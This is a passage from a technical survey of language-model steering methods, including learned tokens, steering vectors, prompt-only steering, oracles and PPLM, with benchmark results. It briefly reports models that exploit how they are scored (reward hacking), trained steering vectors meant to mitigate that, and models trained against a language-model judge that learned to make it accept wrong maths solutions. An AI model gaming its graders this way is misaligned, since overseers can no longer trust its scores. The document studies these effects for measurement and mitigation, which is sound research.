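| Declining with an excuse | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% |
| Giving a wrong answer | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% |

The average was 92%, against 70% for the same training with the plain likelihood objective. Only long text failed, at roughly 1,040 words.

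The method also did well on five harder concepts from the AxBench steering benchmark, such as references to islands or payments. Its average steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.79, compared with 1.82 when the prompt contained a written description of the concept. Gemma itself had written the training answers from those descriptions, so training optimised the word to reproduce the effect of a prompt that already worked, which left little room for a higher score.

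Park and colleagues reached a similar result on Mistral 7B. For short answers, their learned word closed 95.5% of the gap and an instruction closed 94.8%. For answers aimed at schoolchildren, the word closed 69.2%, the instruction 85.7% and LoRA 60.3%. On short answers, LoRA ended up further from the target on average than the untrained model, because some answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. Park and colleagues didn't search for good LoRA settings, so the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

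A learned word seems most useful when the model is too weak to pick up the concept from text. Hewitt and colleagues also defined a word by putting ten examples in the prompt. Averaged over five of the simple concepts, the examples closed 46% of the gap on Gemma, while the trained embedding closed 101%. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% from the examples alone.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) extend the method so that the model can also write the word. They train a second vector for the output side and add questions about the word itself, such as which of two answers contains more of it. They also penalise vectors longer than the median embedding in the vocabulary, since training can otherwise increase their length.

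### Learning the word from definitions

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) collect several definitions of a concept, replace its name with a new token wherever it occurs, and adjust the token's embedding so that Llama 3.1 8B predicts the text of the definitions as well as possible. The training data contain no sample answers. An embedding could memorise a single definition but cannot reproduce many, and the hypothesis is that the best compromise captures the concept.

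The first test was about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs of definitions, which mentioned the term 102 times. The model then answered 1,000 HotpotQA trivia questions without any documents, and another model sorted the answers. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Addition to the system instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
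|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 28.7 | 46.2 |
| Generate the new token | 16.5 | 31.2 | 52.3 |
| Do not generate the new token | 17.6 | 21.9 | 60.5 |
| Do not generate "hallucinations" | 15.5 | 19.1 | 65.4 |
| The same, with all definitions in the prompt | 17.5 | 21.6 | 60.9 |

The token could both increase and reduce hallucinations, as intended. But the model hallucinated less because it answered fewer questions, and the share of its attempted answers that were correct fell slightly, from 46.7% to 44.6%. The ordinary word "hallucinations" worked just as well, so training the token had no benefit here.

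The result was clearer for recasting, a language-teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. Sastre and Rosá tested it on 306 answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren learning English, 215 of which contained errors. When prompted to use "recasting", Llama recast only 16.7% of the faulty answers and openly corrected 78.1%. It recast 62.3% with the token and 94.0% with all the definitions in the prompt.

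The definitions had side effects, however. They led the model to correct 90.1% of the answers that had no mistakes, against 53.8% with the token and 7.7% with no instruction to correct. The prompt also told the model to ask a follow-up question, which it did 98.0% of the time with the token and 63.1% with the definitions. The token was a weaker signal that interfered less with the rest of the prompt.

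Their last test shows that one embedding does not hold an article's specific facts. They trained a token on a 35-page invented article about an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. The model treated the token as a famous tower in that city and could joke about it, but it made up the builder, the height and the dates. With a token trained on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower, the model gave correct facts, but it already knew them.

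### One vector per text, or one for all

A single vector can store a text exactly if it has no other text to fit. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, showed this early on with the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. For each target sentence x₁, …, x_T they started from a random vector z, added it to the hidden states, and adjusted it to maximise

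log p(x₁ | z) + log p(x₂ | x₁, z) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1), z)

At test time the model received z and a start-of-text marker, and had to write out the target sentence. BLEU measured the overlap between its output and the target on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding z in layer 6 at every step gave a score of 100, and adding it there only at the first step gave 99.8. Adding z to the embeddings gave 34.0, and adding it just before the output gave 6.7.

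Such a vector represents a single sentence rather than a concept, and each new sentence needs its own optimisation. To get a vector for sentiment, Subramani and colleagues fitted vectors to 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and took the difference of the two means. They then added a multiple of this difference to the vector for a new sentence. At a multiple of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". When they steered "the taste is excellent!" towards negative sentiment, a multiple of 1.5 produced a string of repeated words and a multiple of 2 produced "the taste is unpleasant". The method performed about as well as a purpose-built system from 2017 and worse than later ones that borrowed from machine translation.

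Most current work fits one vector directly to many questions and answers, which avoids the separate fits. A shared vector cannot store any particular answer, so it has to pick up what the answers have in common.

### How long to keep adding it

An input vector enters the computation once, at its own position. A vector added to hidden states can act at any set of positions, so the update needs a switch:

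hᵢ′ = hᵢ + mᵢαv

where i numbers the token positions and mᵢ is 1 where steering is on and 0 elsewhere. Full steering sets every mᵢ to 1, in the prompt and in the answer. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) switches each position on at random with a fixed probability, to trade some of the concept for fluency. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) decides at each token from what the model has computed so far.

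Written instructions also affect some token positions much more than others. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much instructions change hidden states and found that in some layers almost all of the local change fell on the first few tokens of the question.

The steering strength a model can tolerate also depends on which positions are steered. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest strength for a Gemma model was 3 at all tokens, 5 at all prompt tokens, and 50 at either the last prompt token or all output tokens. For a Llama model, the corresponding strengths were 3, 5 and 80. The models seem to tolerate steering worst when it alters the entire prompt.

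Steering a few positions can be enough because the model stores the vectors that attention needs from every earlier position, so a change at one prompt token can affect every token generated afterwards. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a prompt-only steering vector, PrOSV, which acts only on the first p and last s tokens of the prompt.

PrOSV also fits the strength α together with the direction v. Earlier methods found α by trying many values for every vector. With α fixed at 1, full steering on Gemma-2-2B scored 0.07 on AxBench, against 0.74 with a fitted strength. The fit is unstable if α and v start at the wrong scale, so Bao and colleagues derived a rule from the width n of the hidden states. They initialise α in proportion to √n and the entries of v in proportion to 1/√n, and scale the learning rates the same way. For n = 4,096 the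 factors are 64 and 1/64.

In a small test on ten concepts per model, steering two tokens at each end of the prompt worked best. On Gemma-2-9B this scored 0.92, compared with 0.86 for full steering and 0.71 for steering every prompt token. Steering every prompt token brought in the concept most strongly but made the answers worse. The larger test covered 500 concepts on the Gemma models and 100 on Qwen. Bao and colleagues then gave the models school maths problems while steering them towards 50 of the concepts, all unrelated to the maths.

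| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench score, written prompt | 0.70 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| AxBench score, full steering | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| AxBench score, PrOSV | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Maths accuracy, no steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Maths accuracy, written prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Maths accuracy, full steering | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Maths accuracy, PrOSV | 50.3% | 66.8% | 79.2% |

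PrOSV's lead over full steering on AxBench is small. The difference in maths is much larger and is the better argument for steering only the prompt. But four steered tokens have less effect in a long prompt. On the maths problems, whose prompts ran to about 1,000 tokens, PrOSV's steering score on Gemma-2-2B was 0.39, against 0.70 for full steering. On Qwen, PrOSV scored higher, at 1.08 against 0.90. The written prompt beat both methods on all three models.

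Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, start at the last prompt token and continue for a set number of positions, so a span of five covers that token and the first four words or word pieces of the answer. They call this Prefix Steering. Part of the paper explains why changing one token could do the work of adding an instruction. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. Let the last prompt token have weight a and value u, and let an extra instruction token have weight b and value w, before the head divides by the total weight. Adding the extra token adds b to the total weight and bw to the weighted sum. Now leave that token out and change the last prompt token instead, so that its weight is a + b and its value is

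(au + bw) / (a + b)

The head's output is the same. With a = 1 and b = 3, the token needs weight 4 and a value of one quarter u plus three quarters w. A single added vector can make both changes if some direction in the hidden state affects the token's weight but not its value. The match holds for one head at one layer, with all other states fixed. In OLMo 3 7B, the errors grew with more instruction tokens.

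The same reasoning gives the strength a short span needs. If attention weighs all positions equally, steering one position at strength 12.8 has the same effect as steering 128 positions at 0.1. Zhu and Zhu don't recommend using the matching strength, because reproducing the effect of full steering may also reproduce its damage.

The experiments used Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The directions for sentiment, politeness and safe responses were differences of means from 100 positive and 100 negative sentences. Each method used the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy on a general test. Steering one or five positions kept much of the control of full steering and lost less accuracy. Five positions gave more control than one but lost more accuracy, and full steering was still stronger on some tasks. The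 search covered only four strengths for simple vector addition, each ten times the last, so a finer search might have narrowed the differences.

The most informative tasks asked for a particular format in the last line of a maths solution. Steering at the start still affected that line, even after the reasoning in between. Prompting did well when the format was a boxed answer, which the models may prefer anyway, and steering did better when the format was plain text. The experiments don't show whether the effect persists through the altered hidden states or through the words already written.

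Bao and colleagues warn that vectors made for full steering, including differences of means, can't simply be reused for prompt-only steering, because the best directions differ. Zhu and Zhu, however, successfully used differences of means on one token. Their targets were mostly tone and format, whereas an AxBench concept must appear in an answer about something else, which may require a better direction.

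### Combining, composing and access

A learned word fits into ordinary sentences, so other words can modify it. Park and colleagues asked Mistral for a "~kidmode" answer, using their learned word for child-friendly writing, then for "not ~kidmode" and "anti-~kidmode" answers. Each explanation was more technical than the last. With an added vector, the user can adjust its strength by any amount but can't use a clause to limit it to part of the request.

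Combining two learned words is harder. When Park and colleagues asked for both words at once, the share of the gap closed fell from 95.5% to 84.5% for shortness and from 69.2% to 23.4% for child-friendliness. Hewitt and colleagues saw 52% on prompts that combined two words, each trained with a single phrasing. Training with many phrasings, including negated ones, for about ten times as many steps raised this to 76%. Adding a penalty on long embeddings lowered it to 54%, although the penalty helped with single words and negations.

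Training the words together may work better. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words at once, for answers that were short, full of numbers, and more probable under a Gemini model. The training examples showed one, two or all three properties. On requests for all three, the words scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39 for five examples in the prompt. The examples did better on shortness alone, at 0.92 against 0.74.

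Soft prompts are harder to combine. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) note that a learned prefix usually encodes a whole task, and that two prefixes trained separately don't work together without retraining. They train new words on data where every example needs the target skill, mixed with varied other skills, so that the word has to stand for that skill alone. Existing words can also help a model apply a skill. Several open models did better at the logical operation XOR when the prompt named it than when the prompt described it, though the much rarer name XNOR gave no such help.

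After optimisation, the methods need different kinds of access to the model. Soft prompts and EmbedGrad need a model that accepts vectors as input, and Hou and colleagues note that this rules out commercial models that accept only text. For a learned word, someone has to add one row to the embedding table. The model then runs as before, which Hewitt and colleagues give as a reason for exploring the method. Africa and Holmes rely on the software splitting typed text into tokens it already knows, so that users of the finished model can't reach a learned word by typing its name. Hidden-state vectors need software that intervenes between two layers. With PrOSV, it does so only while the model reads the prompt, and the model then generates the answer without further intervention.

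## Why the search needs an outside judge of the concept

In every method so far, someone had to supply the concept in some form, such as German answers, texts sorted by language, an instruction or a set of definitions. An oracle is whatever the optimiser or the evaluator uses to decide whether the concept is present. It can be a classifier, a language model, a word count or a person, and despite the name it can be wrong.

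### The argument step by step

To find a vector v that makes a model's answers joyful, gradient descent needs a number that depends on v and is low when the answers are joyful.

A language model does produce numbers, but they are probabilities of text. "The parcel arrived on Tuesday" and "I could sing all day" may be equally probable. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(text | joyful) = P(text) × P(joyful | text) / P(joyful)

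The model supplies P(text), and P(joyful) is the same for every text. The remaining factor, P(joyful | text), is a judgement of whether the text is joyful. *Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) makes the same split for positive sentences. It adds the scores of two models, one that scores whether a sentence is well formed and another that scores whether it is positive.

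The missing factor also can't come from the model and the vector alone. If the loss depended only on the model's weights and v, it would have the same minimum whether the user wanted joyful, gloomy or German answers, and one vector can't serve all three goals. So the loss has to include something that differs between the three tasks.

In prompt search, a person can sometimes judge the candidates by reading them, since a prompt like "Answer cheerfully" has an obvious purpose. A person can't tell what a vector of 4,096 numbers does by reading the numbers. Someone could add the vector to the model and read the answers, but that person would then be serving as the outside judge.

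So information about the concept has to come from outside the model and the vector. This does not mean the search needs a classifier, much less a second model, and several methods do without one or both.

### Sorted texts

Difference of means needs an oracle because someone has to sort the texts into two groups before averaging them. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that computing the direction itself involves no learning, only two averages and a subtraction.

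In the toy model from the first section, the German texts had the states (5, 4) and (7, 2), the English texts had (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the difference of means was (4, 3). Suppose one text from each set is mislabeled, so that (7, 2) counts as English and (3, −1) as German. Both means become (4, 1.5), and their difference is (0, 0). Only the sorting changed, so the direction for German must have come from how the texts were sorted.

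Difference of means is also closely related to a classifier. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define a family of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

where Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how states vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. A very large λ drowns out Σ and leaves Δ. A small λ plays down the directions in which texts of the same class differ, as a classical linear classifier does. In the toy model, the formula gives

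w_λ ∝ (3.5, 3.5) + λ/(λ + 2) × (0.5, −0.5)

For large λ this is (4, 3), the difference of means. As λ shrinks, it approaches a multiple of (1, 1), along which both German texts score 9 and both English texts score 2.

Sadeghi and Becker tested how well directions in this family detect and steer concepts in three models, using 2,000 restaurant and shop reviews for sentiment and a set of true and false answers for truthfulness. They compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was at least as close to the difference of means as the direction that detected best. As in the first section, the best directions for detecting and steering differ, but both come from the same labels.

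Sometimes a model writes the texts on request, so nobody has to sort them. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) generated 50 texts with a concept and 50 without it, and built both a difference of means and a probe from them. The request to the model determines each text's label. Wehner and colleagues warn that the writing model's biases and errors can enter the contrast along with the concept.

The quality of the contrast seems to affect steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared length of the difference of means by the total variance within the two sets. In the toy model this ratio is 25/4 = 6.25 with correct sorting and 0 after the misfiling. Across six models and 38 datasets, it correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered. The datasets covered different concepts, though, so the correlation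 could come from careful sorting, from some concepts being easier to steer, or from both.

### Example answers

Training on example answers uses a loss such as −log P(y⁺ | x, v), where x is a question, y⁺ is an answer that shows the concept, and v is the vector being trained. The loss contains only the model's own probabilities, so the concept label comes from the choice of y⁺. If joyful answers are replaced with gloomy ones, the same code will find a gloomy vector. For the learned words in the previous section, the label usually came from the short instruction under which a stronger model wrote the answers. Sastre and Rosá used no example answers and supplied the label through their choice of definitions.

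*Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closer to working without an oracle. It takes a prompt that contains worked examples and adjusts the prompt's token embeddings to make the model more confident in the answers shown there. The method uses no outside score, but it still relies on the prompt's writer to supply correct answers, because it would make wrong ones more probable just as readily.

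An oracle can also do all its judging before the first gradient step, so that its judgements shape the training data but don't enter the loss. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) optimises a steering vector on passages in which a model cheats at a task by exploiting the way it is scored. A language model first labels the passages. A second round of judging then removes those in which the cheat is considered but not carried out, because training on them would produce a vector that makes the model talk about cheating.

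### A model as its own judge

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller*, use the steered model itself as the oracle. Their method, SelfControl, works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to a prompt.
2. Append a sentence such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?" to each answer and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token.
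3. Score each answer by P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), which is the function σ from the previous section applied to log P(Yes) − log P(No). With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 0.75.
4. For the best answer, compute the gradient of the score with respect to the vectors that attention stores for the prompt, take a step along it, and sample again.

SelfControl removes the need for a separate classifier and labelled texts. The question now specifies the concept, so the model must already have a suitable concept of "happy". The recogniser therefore doesn't have to be a different model, but someone still has to write the question.

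In step 4 the answer is fixed, and the gradient changes the vectors the model uses both to write answers and to judge them. A step can therefore raise P(Yes) by making the model more inclined to agree, without making the next answer any happier. Only an outside judge can distinguish this from a real change in tone. For emotional tone, Cai, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the grader and found gains of 4 to 10% over earlier methods, so the steps did change the answers.

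### Models with named concepts built in

Steering would need no search if a model came with a labelled vector for every concept. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built such a model, Steerling-8B, at the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, its hidden state is the sum of a weighted sum of 33,732 named concept embeddings, a weighted sum of unnamed ones, and a remainder. The concept embeddings are model parameters, like token embeddings. To steer towards a concept, the user picks its name, and the software uses the matching embedding as the steering vector in every layer from a chosen one onwards.

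The labels entered during pretraining:

1. Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model from the French company Mistral, tagged 44 million passages with short phrases.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted about 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral's model scored the groups for coherence and named those that passed. After the researchers had merged near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts remained, and they added short fixed lists, including one of about 80 tones.
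3. A smaller model, trained on 2.3 million of these passages, labelled the full corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.
4. Steerling learned to activate a concept somewhere in each passage that carried its label. If kₜ is the activation at token t, the loss uses 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…, the probability that the concept is active at least once.

Another company's model judged whether a passage was about a concept such as tenancy law, long before anyone steered. Madsen and colleagues had people rate candidate names for the concepts. The raters saw only the words most typical of each concept and didn't know where the names came from. The model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is reassuring about the names, but the comparison covered only 34 concepts.

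Steerling also has 101,196 unnamed concept vectors, which it learned without labels. A user can add one of these too, but has to read the results to find out what it brings out. Sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into many separate features, have the same limitation because they also find features without labels, and a person or another model has to name them afterwards.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used such features to train Mancelle-3B, a model with a separate input channel for concepts. They started with 65,536 features from a Google model. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the features' quality from written descriptions and examples, leaving 16,261, and clustering and selection reduced these to 844 units. A user can steer the model by writing one sentence, which the software matches to the units' descriptions. Matching alone produced settings with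 a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of only 0.03 to those computed from labelled texts. A learned correction raised this to 0.41 on new concepts, but the researchers had fitted it to differences of means for other concepts, so they still needed labelled texts even though every unit had a description.

### Kinds of oracle

Oracles differ in what they read, in whether a gradient can pass from their score back to the vector, and in when they act.

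| Oracle | Reads | Gradient to the vector | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | text | only with a workaround | guiding the search, grading |
| Probe | hidden states | yes | guiding the search |
| Rule check | text | no | filtering examples, grading |
| Model judge | text | rarely | filtering examples, grading |

The gradient can't pass through the step where the steered model picks a token, because that choice is discrete. A text classifier takes the chosen tokens as input, so using its gradient requires one of the relaxations from the second section (the next section covers methods that do this). A probe instead takes hidden states as input, and these change smoothly with v. Some judges of hidden states answer in words. For example, the models in *Activation Oracles* (2025) answer yes-or-no questions about a hidden state, such as whether the text is in a particular language.

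Rule checks include counting words from a list and running a language detector. Many language detectors are classifiers, but experimenters use them as pass-or-fail tests. Most model judges are accessed through an interface that returns only text, so gradients can't pass through them. SelfControl is an exception because it uses the same network as both the judge and the steered model.

An oracle can guide a search without supplying gradients. In *Mix and Match*, BERT proposes a new token for a random position, and the sampler accepts or rejects the change based on a combined score for fluency and sentiment, so the sentiment classifier only has to return a number. The evolution strategies of Cai, Huang and He likewise need only the value of the loss.

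The table lists the usual roles, but one oracle can fill several. SelfControl's score guides the search for each prompt. When the researchers later compress many such searches into one reusable prefix, they also use the score to choose which searches to learn from.

### One oracle to train, another to grade

Suppose a crude sentiment classifier counts 2 for each "wonderful", ignores every other word, subtracts 1 and applies σ. A sentence with one "wonderful" scores σ(1) = 0.73, and the word alone repeated four times scores σ(7) = 0.999. The positive review "We laughed all evening and booked again" scores only σ(−1) = 0.27. An optimiser that follows this score will drift towards repetition, and if the same classifier grades the result, the experiment will look completely successful. Adding a fluency score helps less than one might expect, because language models often find further repetition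 probable once it has begun.

The same thing happens with better classifiers. The training oracle's score is the true presence of the concept plus an error. Suppose one text has a true presence of 0.8 and no error, while another has a true presence of 0.1 and an error of +0.85. The search picks the second, which scores 0.95, and the more texts it can reach, the more likely it is to find one with a large positive error. A second oracle, used as the grader, will score that text near 0.1 unless it makes the same mistake. The grader doesn't have to be more accurate than the training oracle, as long as its mistakes fall on different texts.

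*Mix and Match* scored its 20-token texts with both the classifier that guided the sampler and an outside classifier. The guiding classifier found the intended sentiment in 96.3% of texts and the outside one in 65.9%, although both were BERT models trained on Yelp reviews. An older method, PPLM, scored 74.5% and 57.6%, so the new method's lead was 22 points with the guiding classifier but 8 with the outside one. The outside classifier also makes mistakes. On another task, it accepted only 85.6% of sentences that people had rewritten to the intended sentiment.

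In another experiment in *Mix and Match*, the sampler rewrote sentences about story characters to give the characters more or less agency, for example turning "mary needed new shoes" into "mary got new shoes". Two very different oracles, a classifier and a list of verbs, each measured success. The table gives the percentage of sentences that passed.

| What guided the rewriting | Passed the classifier | Passed the verb list |
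|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Classifier | 96.5 | 69.0 |
| Verb list | 23.1 | 86.0 |
| Both | 90.2 | 89.4 |

Each oracle gave high scores when it had guided the search and lower scores when it hadn't. In the last row, the search had optimised against both measures, so neither is an independent check on those results, even though they look best.

Outside graders can also disagree with each other. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022) used three outside sentiment classifiers. Texts steered with film-review data did worse on the grader trained on Yelp, and texts steered with Yelp data did worse on the grader trained on film reviews. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) used two outside graders, one trained on the same data as the guiding classifier and one trained on film reviews. Using both is sensible because the first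 can expose quirks of the guiding classifier and the second can expose quirks of its training data.

Model judges can be exploited in the same way. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that models trained against a language-model judge of maths answers easily learned to make it accept wrong solutions. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every explanation began with stock phrases full of the keywords the judge favoured. The score rose although the phrases added nothing, much as with "wonderful".

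A judge from another company may not be enough. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites evidence that models from different developers make increasingly similar mistakes, and reports that a jury passes on a doubt its members share. A different kind of grader is safer. If the concept is German, a language detector could guide the search and a German speaker could read a sample of the answers.

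The roles can overlap even without a search, as they did with Steerling. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) steered it towards 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. On scales from 0 to 2, the concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783 and text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen's judge was a Mistral model. Madsen and colleagues also used one as their steering judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, which had tagged the training passages and named the concepts. If that model has a skewed understanding of a concept, it could skew the training labels and then reward the same skew when grading. Rescoring the same texts with a different judge, or with people, would show how much this matters.

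The grader also needs checking, on examples that nobody used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes tuning a judge until it exactly matched human labels on 80% of a set drawn from 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same judge matched them on 51.9%.

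## Optimising through a classifier

A classifier can guide a search directly if a gradient runs from its score back to the vector that steers the model. The simplest such classifier is a linear probe, which gives a hidden state h the score

f(h) = w · h + b

and the probability σ(f(h)), with σ as in the third section. Raising one number in h by a small amount raises the score by that amount times the matching number in w. The gradient of f is therefore w, whatever h is. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, define classifier guidance as adding a multiple of the gradient to the hidden state. For a linear probe this gives

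h′ = h + α∇f(h) = h + αw

which is ordinary vector steering with the probe's weights as the steering vector. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* builds one of its vectors in exactly this way. The gradient of log σ(f(h)), another common choice, is (1 − σ(f(h)))w. It points the same way and shrinks as the probability approaches 1, so any number of such steps still adds up to one multiple of w.

### Holding the length fixed

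Let h = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The score w·h + b is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.40. Adding 2w to h gives (2.2, 1.6), which raises the score to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83.

Von Rütte and colleagues then shrink the sum back to the original state's norm (its length). In the example, h has length 1 and the sum has length 2.72, so rescaling gives (0.81, 0.59). The score falls to −0.04 and the probability to 0.49. The rescaled state points in the same direction as the sum, so most of the probe's rise from 0.40 to 0.83 came from the extra length. With the length fixed at 1, w · h can't exceed 1, so this probe's probability can't go above 0.5 at any strength.

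A probe trained on states of unit length, like that of von Rütte and colleagues, doesn't have this problem, because it gives the sum and its rescaled version the same probability. But rescaling also shrinks the part of h at right angles to w, which no probe score shows. Adding 2w leaves the length of that part at 0.8, and rescaling reduces it to 0.29. If that part carries the content of the question, holding the norm fixed removes more than 60% of it.

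Whether the length affects the model itself is less obvious. *Angular Steering* (2025) argues that it mostly doesn't, because each layer normalises its input, and therefore recommends rotating states instead of adding to them. However, each layer adds its update to the unnormalised state, so the same update turns a short state further than a long one.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested this on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering one layer about three quarters of the way through. Probes on unit-length states detected sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness about as well as probes on raw states, and probes that received only the length did little better than chance. Rescaling after an ordinary addition made little difference. But when they turned every state until its cosine with the concept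 direction was 0.7, keeping the old length greatly increased the model's perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about a text, and a value of 40 corresponds to choosing among 40 equally likely tokens at each step. Making the states 1.2 times longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the concept measures by at most about 2.5 points.

They suggest that a strongly steered state of fixed length has too little room for anything except the concept. The arithmetic is consistent with this. At a cosine of 0.7, only √(1 − 0.7²), or 0.71 of the length, is left for everything else, and making the state 1.2 times longer raises this to 0.86 of the original length. Von Rütte and colleagues, however, found it important to keep the length constant, perhaps because they steered between 8 and 32 layers at once and extra length accumulates from layer to layer.

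With or without rescaling, a linear probe's gradient is only as useful as the probe's weights. Von Rütte and colleagues trained probes for concepts such as humour, creativity and truthfulness, using 384 examples for each. Logistic regression detected concepts best, but the difference of means steered better on average in three of four models, measured by the gain in the concept divided by the loss of fluency. Better detection clearly went with better steering only for truthfulness.

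*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) is more discouraging. It started with a probe that predicted whether a model's answer would be correct, and tried seven ways of using this to improve answers, including the probe's weights, the gradient of a probe's score and small trained adapters. None consistently changed the success rate on new questions, although the tests were small. The added directions did affect the model's output, so the failure wasn't a bug in how they were applied.

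Guidance can do more than add a fixed vector when the gradient passes through something non-linear, such as the language model's own layers or a larger classifier.

### Plug and Play Language Models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used the language model's own layers. Its method, PPLM, is the baseline in the *Mix and Match* comparison of the previous section. PPLM combines a frozen GPT-2 of 345 million parameters with a small attribute model that estimates P(a | x), the probability that text x has attribute a. For topics, the attribute model is a list of words, and its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives those words as the next token. For sentiment, it is a one-layer classifier that takes the average of GPT-2's output states as input and has about a thousand weights per attribute.

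PPLM changes the keys and values, the vectors that the model stores at every layer for each past token so that attention can use them later. Call this store H and the change to it ΔH, which starts at zero. For every new token, PPLM does the following:

1. Run the model and compute log P(a | x).
2. Compute the gradient g of this score with respect to ΔH, and update ΔH ← ΔH + αg / ‖g‖^γ, where α is the step size and γ controls how far the length of g counts. Repeat this 3 to 10 times.
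3. Run the model with H + ΔH and draw the next token from the new probabilities.

Although the sentiment classifier is linear, its gradient passes back through GPT-2's layers to reach H, so the push is different for every text and every token. The classifier also has to score a next token that hasn't been generated yet. Dathathri and colleagues therefore average the token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities, and pass this average forward in place of a token, much like the mixtures in the second section.

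They warn that such updates, left unchecked, quickly produce "fooling examples", and add two terms to keep the text fluent. The first is a small penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's probabilities are from the original ones. The second acts at sampling, where the next token comes from

p_new(w) ∝ p̃(w)^c × p(w)^(1−c)

with p̃ the altered probabilities, p the original ones and c between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose the altered model finds two words equally probable, while the original found one of them a million times less probable than the other. With c = 0.9, the unlikely word ends up 1,000,000^0.1, or about four times, less probable.

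PPLM can also draw several texts, discard repetitive ones and keep the one with the highest attribute score. Dathathri and colleagues tested this selection step and the gradient updates separately. They generated 420 texts per variant across seven topics, and a smaller set for positive and negative sentiment. People compared the texts in pairs and rated fluency from 1 to 5, and a separate classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews, graded the sentiment.

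| | On topic (people) | Fluency, topic texts | Right sentiment (people) | Right sentiment (classifier) | Fluency, sentiment texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Best of several samples | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 |

For topics, nearly all the improvement came from the gradient updates, because GPT-2 rarely drifts onto a given topic by itself and so there are few on-topic samples to select from. For sentiment, picking the best of several samples worked as well as the gradient updates and kept the text much more fluent, but only the two combined gave most texts the intended sentiment. The classifier's scores are higher than the human annotators' and vary less between methods, probably because annotators could answer "neither"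 and the classifier couldn't.

The word lists also brought in related words that weren't on them. When steered towards science, GPT-2 wrote about a question that had puzzled many philosophers, and only then used its first word from the list, "laws". Steering with the sentiment classifier also gave some odd results, such as a passage about chickenpox when the model was steered to continue "The chicken" negatively.

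Without any training of the language model, PPLM performed about as well as CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with style codes. People judged PPLM's texts to be on topic more often than CTRL's (56.0% against 50.0%), but to have the right sentiment less often (70.0% against 76.7%).

### Training a soft prompt through a text classifier

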